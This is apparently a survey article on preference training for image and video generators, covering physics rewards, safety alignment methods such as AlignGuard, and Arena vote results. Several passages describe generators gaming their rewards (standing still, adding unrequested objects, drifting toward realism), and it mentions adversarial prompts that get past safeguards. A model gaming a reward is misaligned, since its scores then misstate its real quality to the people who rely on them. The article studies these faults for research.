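To compare the reward with human judgement, the team had six annotators judge 1,200 pairs of videos on body structure, balance and naturalness. Excluding ties, the reward matched the annotators' choice about 80% of the time, while most existing measures did so between 50% and 66% of the time. The reward's rank correlation with human judgement was more modest, at 0.38, but higher than the 0.16 for VideoAlign's motion score.

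The same study supports DenseDPO's finding about raters. Dynamic degree had a correlation of −0.14 with the annotators' judgements, so annotators had a slight tendency to find the less active video more realistic.

The team then trained two fast versions of Wan with the DiffusionNFT loss. Both have 1.3 billion parameters and need only four denoising steps:

| Measure | Causal Forcing, before | Causal Forcing, after | FastWan, before | FastWan, after |
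|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body movement | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| Contact | 0.739 | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.805 |
| Forces | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
| VideoPhy (physical common sense) | 4.06 | 4.29 | 3.90 | 4.39 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.631 | 0.411 | 0.928 | 0.420 |

People also preferred the results. In 1,487 comparisons among seven models, the trained model had an Elo rating of 1621, compared with 1553 for Causal Forcing and 1604 for the much larger Wan2.2 14B. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer it to Causal Forcing about 60% of the time and to Wan2.2 14B about 52% of the time. The second lead is small enough to be chance.

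But dynamic degree fell by 35% on one generator and 55% on the other. This is unsurprising, because a person who stands still doesn't slide, overextend a joint or use much effort, and so scores close to the maximum. The reward also doesn't take the prompt as an input, so it can't penalize a figure skater who never jumps when the prompt asks for a jump. Only the KL penalty discourages standing still.

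The team checked whether the trained model still performed the requested actions. Gemini rated 21.5% of its videos as showing the full action, up from 13.9%. Human judges found the pace appropriate in 87% of videos, down from 88%. Some of the lost movement was therefore probably flailing or flicker, but the share of videos that moved too slowly also rose from 3% to 8%.

The gains are weak evidence of better physics in general. The simulator checks how a human body moves and stands, so it cannot assess pouring water, colliding cars or breaking glass. It also depends on the 3D reconstruction, whose body model always has two arms, so the reward cannot directly penalize a third. The VideoPhy score covers more kinds of physics, but it comes from another learned judge, and its correlation with human judgement was only 0.14 in the team's own study.

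MotionInsight covers animals, vehicles and everyday objects as well as people, but its developers consider it less suitable for smoke, fire, fluids and materials that deform a lot, because these have no clear outline to follow.

### Length, cost and sound

Longer videos are more likely to contain a fault. If each second has a 10% chance of a visible fault, and faults occur independently, 59% of five-second clips are clean but only 12% of twenty-second clips are. If raters compared two twenty-second clips, both would have faults about 77% of the time, so raters would usually be comparing one set of faults with another.

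In practice, faults are not independent. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of training methods, that small errors in individual frames accumulate over time. A face may drift slowly until it belongs to a different person, even though no single second looks wrong. Labelling each second separately would miss this, but a judge that watches the whole video may overlook details.

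The training clips are also short. DenseDPO uses clips of up to five seconds, and Choi and colleagues use clips of three and a half seconds. A reward computed on such clips can't directly discourage an error that first appears after twenty seconds.

Longer training clips would help, but even short ones take a lot of computing time. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, generating a clip, scoring it and updating the model took about 82 seconds of GPU time per video. In Chang and colleagues' Swap-Pair experiments, a full training step on 64 images took about as long on one GPU. The comparison is rough because the generators and probably the hardware differ, but it suggests that one short video can take as much computation as dozens of images.

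With Flow-GRPO, the same clips took 2.3 times as much computation. DenseDPO doesn't generate new videos during training, but it still needed 64 GPUs for about 16 hours, plus the time to generate the video pairs.

Scoring videos also takes time. *PhyMotion* reports 4.7 seconds per video for HPSv3, 2.8 for its own reward and 0.25 for VideoAlign's motion score. Running its reward's simulator in parallel with other work reduced the simulator's effect on total training time to 7%, compared with 35% for HPSv3.

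Sound adds another difficulty for generators that produce it together with the picture. A single vote on the whole clip has to cover the sound, the picture and their timing, so a vote against the clip doesn't show which of them was at fault. For example, when a ball hits the floor, the picture and the thud may each be excellent, but a rater may still reject the clip because the thud comes a quarter of a second late.

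The video rewards described here don't measure any of this. VideoAlign scores the picture, the movement and the match to the prompt, and the optical-flow reward and PhyMotion use only the frames. None of VBench's 16 measures covers sound either. A generator trained on these rewards could therefore get worse at matching sound to picture without its scores changing.

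## Can preference training teach a generator what not to produce?

Preference training can make a generator produce harmful images less often, but only if harm affects which image people prefer, and in most image datasets it hardly does. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice for language models, where the preferred reply to a harmful request is a refusal, but image datasets contain no such reply.

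### What raters were told about harm

*ImageReward* told its annotators that harmlessness and fidelity usually matter more than the match to the prompt, so a toxic image that follows the prompt should normally rank below a milder one that doesn't. Nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people. However, annotators could skip a limited number of tasks that upset them, so the dataset may have fewer judgements of the most disturbing images.

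Users of Pick-a-Pic chose the image they liked. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts that contained listed phrases, banned users who generated sexual or similar content, and later filtered the data again. This keeps most unsafe images out, but it also gives a reward model few examples of an unsafe image losing. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues name prompt match and visual appeal as the factors that influence preference. ChatGPT rewrote the prompts, which also removed much of their unsafe content.

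Including harmlessness ratings in preference data can reduce unsafe output. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares reward models trained with and without these ratings from *VisionPrefer*, a preference dataset labelled by a multimodal language model. On unsafe prompts, an automatic detector flagged 4.4% of images when the ratings were included and 20.2% when they were left out.

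For video, *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness for 51,691 pairs. On potentially harmful prompts, the two votes conflicted 53.39% of the time. Unrelated votes would conflict about half the time, so the figure is weak evidence for the tension between the two aims that the paper describes. It does suggest that helpfulness votes barely predict votes on harm, which is reason enough to ask about harm separately.

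### Why refusal transfers badly

A pure image generator has to return some picture, so it can't decline a request and explain why, as a chatbot can. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, expect a safe diffusion model to "refuse or alter" harmful prompts, but such a generator can only alter them unless some convention for refusing is added.

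Dai and colleagues had a video generator produce several videos per prompt, scored them on helpfulness and harmlessness, and fine-tuned the generator on the best. Helpfulness clearly improved, but harmlessness barely changed. If every candidate for a harmful prompt is harmful, fine-tuning on the best one can't teach the generator a harmless alternative.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to prefer one of two visual refusals, either a black image or the unsafe image with a warning sign on top, and compared these with a safe picture of a similar scene. The table also shows two measures on ordinary captions, FID (lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and CLIPScore (higher is better).

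| Preferred response to an unsafe prompt | Unsafe output | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black image | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Similar safe image | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The black image did the most damage to ordinary pictures, perhaps because it has nothing in common with any prompt.

Refusal becomes possible again when a language model handles the request first. It can decline in words, or rewrite the prompt before the generator sees it. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) rewards rewriting with

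R = (1 − harm score of the image) + β × similarity between the image and the original prompt.

With β = 1, an image with a harm score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.30 gets a reward of 0.40, while a milder version with scores of 0.1 and 0.25 gets 1.15. The similarity term discourages the rewriter from replacing every risky request with an unrelated harmless image, such as a flower. But the generator itself doesn't change, so anyone who can send it prompts directly bypasses the protection.

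### Pairing a safe image with an unsafe one

AlignGuard, originally called SafetyDPO, changes the generator by training it on pairs of unsafe and safe images. It starts from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. For each concept, a language model writes unsafe prompts, then rewrites each one to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The generator to be trained makes an image from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were used for training. No one rated the images, because the method assumes that the safe image in each pair is always preferred.

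The loss applies Diffusion-DPO to each pair twice:

loss = L_DPO(safe image over unsafe image, given the unsafe prompt) + L_DPO(safe image over unsafe image, given the safe prompt).

The first term teaches the generator to answer an unsafe prompt with the safe picture. On its own, this term also teaches the generator to ignore part of the prompt. The second term counters that by teaching it to answer the safe prompt with the same picture. Removing the second term raised unsafe output from 7% to 16% and lowered CLIPScore to 30.78.

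Diffusion-DPO tends to make a generator worse at producing the losing image, which is partly the aim here. But as with closely matched videos, it could also make the generator worse at the harmless parts that both images share.

Training one model on all the categories together worked less well, so the team trained a small set of added weights for each category and merged them. For each neuron, they compared the category models on 100 unsafe prompts and kept the weights from the one that most often responded most strongly. The categories overlap considerably. The weights trained on hate cut unsafe sexual output from 54% to 11%, while those trained on sexual content cut it to 16%.

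The next table shows the share of unsafe images before and after training. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are sets of human-written prompts not used in training.

| Generator | AlignGuard's test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% | 69.77 → 70.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% | 70.45 → 71.99 |
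| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% | 68.90 → 75.20 |

Automatic classifiers labeled which images were unsafe, so these figures include the classifiers' mistakes. The reduction also held against four automated methods for finding prompts that get past safeguards. With these methods, the model produced unsafe images 43% to 67% of the time before this training and 7% to 12% after it.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

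*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed pairs with GRPO on new images. For an unsafe prompt, an ordinary reward would give the highest score to the image that depicts the harmful content most faithfully, so the method changes the prompt's vector before computing the reward. It finds a direction v that points from the average unsafe description to the average safe one. If a prompt's vector z points in the unsafe direction, the method replaces it with z + 0.5v, rescaled to length 1.

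Suppose v is the first axis and an unsafe prompt has the vector (−0.6, 0.8). An unsafe image that matches the prompt exactly scores 1.00, and a safe image at (0, 1) scores 0.80. After the change, the prompt's vector is about (−0.12, 0.99), so the unsafe image scores 0.87 and the safe one 0.99. The score still depends on the rest of the request, but the harmful part of the prompt's vector is now small.

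The team trained two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on I2P. The nudity detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits, so the table includes a second count that excludes them.

| Version | Nudity detections | Without feet, bellies and armpits | Inappropriate images, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| Safe and unsafe descriptions | 31 | 4 | 18.1% |
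| Unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 3 | 33.4% |

The paper's abstract cites 15 detections and 18.07% inappropriate images together, but no single version achieved both. The version with both kinds of description is better because its extra detections are nearly all feet, bellies and armpits. Although its training prompts for unsafe content were about nudity, violent output also fell, from 46.3% to 17.3%.

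With a cruder reward that simply penalized any match with an unsafe prompt, the generator became safer largely by making worse pictures. The average nudity score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49. With the steered reward, the nudity score was 0.002 and FID was 98.52.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) drops the assumption that the safe image always wins. The generator receives information about the user, and each user has banned and allowed categories. For an unsafe prompt, the safe image wins if the user has banned that category, and the unsafe image wins if the user has allowed it. This suits people with different limits, but the generator must still be able to make the unsafe image.

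### What happens to ordinary prompts?

FID and CLIPScore barely changed in most of AlignGuard's tests, but these measures can miss a wrong colour or a missing object. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retested other safety methods with TIFA, which breaks each prompt into questions and checks the answers against the image. Unsafe output is averaged over five sets of unsafe or adversarial prompts.

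| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with | Unsafe output | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| SLD (steers during sampling) | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES improved FID, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points overall and by 13 points on prompts about food. DES and AdvUnlearn retrain the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into vectors. Yousaf and colleagues found that this retraining pushes the vectors for harmless prompts closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours, so the generator more easily loses details such as "three" or "yellow". Their method, SAGE, adds penalties to DES for both changes and recovers most of the loss.

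The table does not include AlignGuard or any method that uses preference pairs, so AlignGuard's effect on fine details could be smaller or larger than the effects shown there. SafeDiffusion-R1's GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, but its training included more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's. Training on nudity prompts alone raised the score to 44.1%.

### Ranked low or removed?

A generator may produce a harmful image because training failed to rank the image below a safe alternative, or because the generator retains the ability to make it and an unusual prompt triggers that ability. Under the KL formula, preference training changes only the ranking, because it never reduces an output's probability to zero.

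Suppose training multiplies the odds of an unsafe image by exp(−4), or about 0.018. A prompt that used to produce unsafe images half the time would then produce them 1.8% of the time, but one that used to produce them 99% of the time would still do so 64% of the time. The same training can therefore look successful on typical prompts and fail on those most likely to produce unsafe images.

Liu and colleagues treat AlignGuard's resistance to adversarial prompts as a test of whether harmful concepts have been removed. The low rates of harmful output show that the model's learned preference for safe images holds across a wide range of prompts, but they are equally consistent with a model that can still produce harmful images and rarely does. It is clearer that the ability remains when a method retrains only the text encoder, because the network that draws the image keeps its original weights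 and training changes only how it responds to text.

A generator can also be harmless because it is weak. When Dai and colleagues gave 300 harmful prompts to four open video models, most of the harmless results occurred because the models failed to follow the prompt. Ordinary preference training that improves prompt-following could make such a model more dangerous.

### What commercial developers rely on

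Liu and colleagues report that commercial image generators ban certain words, check prompts with language models, and inspect finished images with classifiers. They don't list preference training among these safeguards. Their sources date from 2022 and 2023 and include OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, so the list isn't evidence of what developers use for generators released in 2025 and 2026.

Prompt and output checks don't change the generator, and anyone who has the weights can turn the checks off. Filtering the training data is the only common safeguard that aims to stop a generator from learning to draw harmful content, but large web collections still contain harmful images after filtering. Preference training changes the weights, so its effect remains when the developer releases the model openly. However, a user can leave out AlignGuard's added weights unless the developer merges them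 into the model.

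## Do people prefer the trained models in blind comparisons?

Most results on preference training come from automatic scorers or panels of a few dozen raters. Public voting sites provide a much larger test. On Arena (formerly LMArena), users see the outputs of two unnamed models for the same prompt and vote for one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two image generators with a reward model trained on about five million Arena votes, then put the generators on the site for users to judge.

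### Reading an Elo score

Arena reports Elo scores. If two models have scores R_1 and R_2, the expected share of votes for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_1 − R_2) / 400)).

Elo scores are Bradley-Terry scores multiplied by about 174. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win 53% of comparisons, rising to 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Only differences between scores on the same leaderboard are meaningful, so a score of 1200 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1200 on another.

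### Rewarding what the prompt asks for and nothing more

The Arena reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, with a small added layer that outputs one score. Its training votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover images from more than 100 generators. The team removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained the model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Their main test generator was FLUX.2-dev, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. When they used the Arena score as the only reward, the score kept rising, but the generator increasingly left out things specified in the prompt, so they added two checklists.

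The faithfulness checklist covers what should be in the image. Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each image. Some questions depend on others. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, one question is whether there are skulls and another is whether they are tiny. If there are no skulls, the second automatically counts as a "no". The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

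A generator can satisfy this checklist by adding too much. One prompt specified that children's toys should appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint checklist therefore covers what should be absent, such as unrequested objects or the wrong background or style.

Extra detail is welcome, however, when the prompt is as open as "cat in red moccasins". A language model labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and a gate applies the constraints only to strict prompts, about 31% of the total. To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 400 prompts themselves. They agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time (a kappa of about 0.75). The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict.

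Training puts the three rewards on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each batch, and adds them with equal weight:

R = preference + faithfulness + g × constraints,

where g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise.

### Vetoes on known exploits

The team then examined 205 failures of a generator trained on this reward and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt named another style, such as storybook illustration. The team wrote a check for each fault. The judge can detect garbled lettering in a single image. It checks for realism by comparing the image with the untrained generator's version, in both orders, because one image doesn't show how far the style has moved.

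When a check finds a fault that conflicts with the prompt, it sets any positive preference score to 0 and leaves a negative one unchanged. Suppose an image for a strict prompt scores 1.5 on preference, −0.5 on faithfulness and 0.2 on constraints, for a total of 1.2. If the image contains garbled lettering, its preference score becomes 0 and the total falls to −0.3. An image with a preference score of −0.8 keeps that score with or without the fault.

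The veto gives no reward for passing a check, so the generator has no new score to exploit. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the model trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the original model. A model trained with a separate reward for passing the checks, instead of the veto, won only 52.6%.

In the last stage, the team averaged the weights learned in two runs, one with vetoes and one without. The two models had different weaknesses. Out of 1,000 test prompts, one clearly lost to the original on 204 and the other on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts.

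### Which parts of the recipe mattered?

Two automatic judges compared each trained model with the original FLUX.2-dev on those 1,000 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders:

| Training reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mix published with *DiffusionNFT* | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Arena preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
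| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus gated constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

In the first row, training with the same algorithm but older rewards, including PickScore and HPSv2, made this strong generator much worse. Training on the preference or faithfulness reward alone also gave poor results, but combining the two produced a model that beat the original under both judges.

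The effects of the later additions are harder to separate because the 95% intervals are about 2.5 points either way. The vetoes made no clear difference to the overall win rate. Averaging gained only a point or two with the Arena reward model, but more with PickScore. The evidence for the gate is stronger, since applying the constraints to every prompt lowered the Gemini win rate from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena reward and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore. GPT-5.4's judgments showed almost no difference with the Arena reward but a large one with PickScore.

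### Do more votes make a better reward?

Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev with earlier versions of the Arena reward model, saved partway through its training. All the runs used preference, faithfulness and gated constraints, with Gemini as the judge:

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
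| About 5.6 million (all) | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase added seven points, and the remaining 56-fold increase added three and a half. Even the first gain may not come entirely from more votes. Training used about 1,000 votes per update and used each vote once, so the reward model with 10,000 votes received only about ten updates. Several passes over the same 10,000 votes might have produced a better reward model.

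The choice of judge also affects the comparison between training sets. PickScore's training set is about a tenth as large as Arena's and much older. With the full recipe, the PickScore-trained generator had a lower win rate than the Arena-trained one with Gemini as the judge (62.6% against 66.0%), but a higher one with GPT-5.4 (62.3% against 57.2%). It is therefore unclear how much Arena's extra votes help when the checklists are used.

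### The result with live voters

On Arena, the original FLUX.2-dev scored 1133 and the final trained version scored 1202. The gain of 69 points implies that users would choose the trained version in about 60% of direct comparisons. If the published margins are independent 95% intervals, the true gain lies between about 50 and 88 points, or 57% to 62% of votes. The version without vetoes or averaging scored 1190, so it had 57 of the 69 points gained.

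The gain was smaller on Ideogram 4, which was already the highest-ranked open model. Its score rose from 1204 to 1224, which implies that the trained version would win 53% of comparisons with the original. This generator was also easier to damage. When it was trained on the Arena preference score alone, it won only 27% of comparisons with the original with Gemini as the judge, and 29% with GPT-5.4. Training also weakened its ability to render text, so the team had to add a reward for correct lettering.

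The live votes help calibrate the automatic judges. For FLUX.2-dev, the implied human win rate of 60% is between Gemini's 66% and GPT-5.4's 57%. For Ideogram 4, the win rates from both judges, 55% and 62%, were higher than the public's.

The team ran each setting with a single random seed, so they can't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also saved five checkpoints from each run and reported the one that did best on the test prompts. If the five were equally good, picking the best would raise a win rate by up to about 1.5 points, which is too little to explain the main result but enough to make the smaller differences uncertain. The final model also won 60.1% of comparisons on 791 outside prompts that the team had not used for training or for choosing a checkpoint.

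The team probably used the test prompts to design the vetoes. It examined 205 failures, which is almost the same as the number of test prompts on which the earlier model clearly lost (204).

The live test avoids these problems, but it isn't independent of the reward. The reward model had learned from votes on the same site, and all six researchers list Arena's company as an affiliation. New users judged new images without knowing which model had made them, so the gain is real for Arena's users. However, a model trained on Arena users' preferences has an advantage on the site that it might not have with other users.

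### Developers that compare the same model before and after

A finished generator's rank depends on its base model, its fine-tuning examples, any prompt rewriting and its preference training. Raters can isolate the effect of preference training only by comparing the same model before and after it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a blind comparison for an Alibaba image generator in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They trained one copy of the generator with GRPO to make images from text and another to edit images, then trained a single model to imitate both. The text-to-image rewards covered the match to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. The editing rewards covered whether the model followed the instruction and kept a person's face recognizable.

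| Generator | Elo before | Elo after | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 | 1202 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 | 1224 | 53% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, text to image | 1115 | 1193 | 61% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, editing | 1256 | 1349 | 63% |

The starting score for Qwen-Image-2.0 calls for some caution. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model a score of 1168 on LMArena in April 2026, 53 points above the starting score in the table. The two scores may come from different leaderboards, since the Qwen developers also run their own voting site, or from different versions of the model. If they came from the same leaderboard, the gain over the version already listed there would be only 25 points.

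Xu and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on individual ratings from 1 to 5 led to better images than one trained on preference pairs. They attribute this to the fact that a rating shows how good an image is, while a pair shows only which image is better. But their evidence is a set of example images, and the two annotation tasks also used different criteria. Raters who scored single images judged quality and physical correctness, while those who compared pairs had to prioritize how well the image matched the prompt.

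For video, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) evaluates fine-tuning and preference training separately. It describes NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, the generator that Ye and colleagues used to test DDRL. The developers fine-tuned separate copies on curated videos from five domains, such as driving and robotic manipulation, and human voters preferred each copy to the original in its own domain. They then merged the copies and applied reinforcement learning with VideoAlign as the reward. On average, voters preferred the version with reinforcement learning, whether it started from the merged model or the original.

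Fine-tuning and merging raised the model's combined VideoAlign score for text-to-video from 1.08 to 1.23, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 1.74. This comparison favours reinforcement learning, because VideoAlign was also the training reward. As in DDRL, the reinforcement-learning stage included a denoising loss on real videos, here the ones used for fine-tuning. When the developers applied this stage to the original model, they also trained it on those curated videos for the first time. The merged model had already learned from them, so its improvement is better evidence that the reward itself helped.

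*ContentV* (2025), a report on training a video generator with limited computing power, also compares successive stages, but uses VideoAlign instead of human judges. Fine-tuning mainly improved how well the videos matched the prompt, with a 61% win rate on that measure. Preference training mainly improved visual quality, with an 89% win rate. *Wan-Image* (2026) likewise compares an image generator after reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned version it started from. Its developers used different prompts for the two stages so that the generator couldn't get a high reward by relying on memorized fine-tuning examples.

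### Comparisons with rival models

Many other published human evaluations compare a finished generator with its competitors. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a text-to-video model with DPO on pairs labelled by people, then with online reinforcement learning. The developers started with DPO because they found that existing reward models couldn't distinguish fine differences in motion. They illustrate the effect of each stage with sample frames.

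In HunyuanVideo's own human evaluation, more than 100 professional assessors compared the finished model with rivals on 300 prompts. They preferred HunyuanVideo to Wan2.2 in 34.9% of cases and Wan2.2 in 17.8%. They rated the two equally good in 6.6% and equally bad in 40.7%.

The report gives this as a "win rate" of 17.1%, meaning wins minus losses. *TeleBoost* (2026), which describes another preference-trained video generator, reports a win rate of 71.2% and a margin of 32.7 points against Wan2.2's image-to-video model. Those two numbers are consistent if the win rate excludes ties. Calculated that way, HunyuanVideo's win rate over Wan2.2 on text-to-video would be 66%, so most of the gap between 17.1% and 71.2% comes from the different definitions.

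ByteDance's reports on its Seedance video generators show why a high rank can't be credited to one training stage. For *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the developers trained the generator directly on the combined score of three reward models, covering basic quality, motion and aesthetics. Annotators picked the best and worst videos on one quality at a time, and the best had to be at least as good as the worst on everything else, which should make it clearer why a video won. The report's only evidence for this stage is rising reward curves and sample frames.

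The same developers also fine-tuned several copies of the model on curated videos, merged the copies, and had a language model rewrite each user's prompt as a detailed caption. All of these steps affect how the finished system ranks.

The successor, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), led Arena's text-to-video ranking by 79 points in April 2026. That lead is almost the same size as the gain for Qwen-Image-2.0, but it is over a competitor, Google's Veo 3.1, which has a different architecture, data and training. *RewardDance* (2025) similarly compares Seedance 1.0, trained with a larger reward model, with Veo 3.0. Human evaluators gave Seedance 1.66 for matching the prompt and Veo 1.63.

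Prompt rewriting and other software around the generator can change a model's rank without any training. NVIDIA entered a text-to-image version of *Cosmos 3* (2026) on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with an "agentic harness", software that lets an AI agent operate the generator. It ranked first among open models and fourth overall in May 2026. On Arena in September, the agentic version scored 1168, below the untrained Ideogram 4. In the automatic tests of FLUX.2-dev, by contrast, the same language model rewrote the prompts for both the trained and the original model, so rewriting can't explain the difference between them.

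*LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes how its developers dealt with a known fault, in which training on HPSv3 alone made their videos more static. They counteracted this with a motion reward, and gave the motion scorer black-and-white versions of the videos so that it wouldn't reward particular colours. The report documents the effect with reward curves and example frames.

### What a blind vote leaves out

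A vote between two outputs shows which one the voter prefers, but not whether either is good. When assessors compared HunyuanVideo with Wan2.2, they rejected both videos more often than they preferred HunyuanVideo's. A site that records only wins and losses would leave out those rejections.

A generator can also win more votes on single images by producing less variety. In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. If voters split evenly when both images are in style A, a generator that always produces A would win 55% of comparisons with one that produces each style half the time. That is a gain of 35 Elo points, half the gain of FLUX.2-dev, without any single image getting better. Ban and colleagues don't report a measure of variety, so we can't tell from their results whether part of the model's gain came from a loss of variety.

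The results also depend on which prompts people enter. An unsafe image loses only if someone enters a prompt that produces it and then votes against it, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model is safe.
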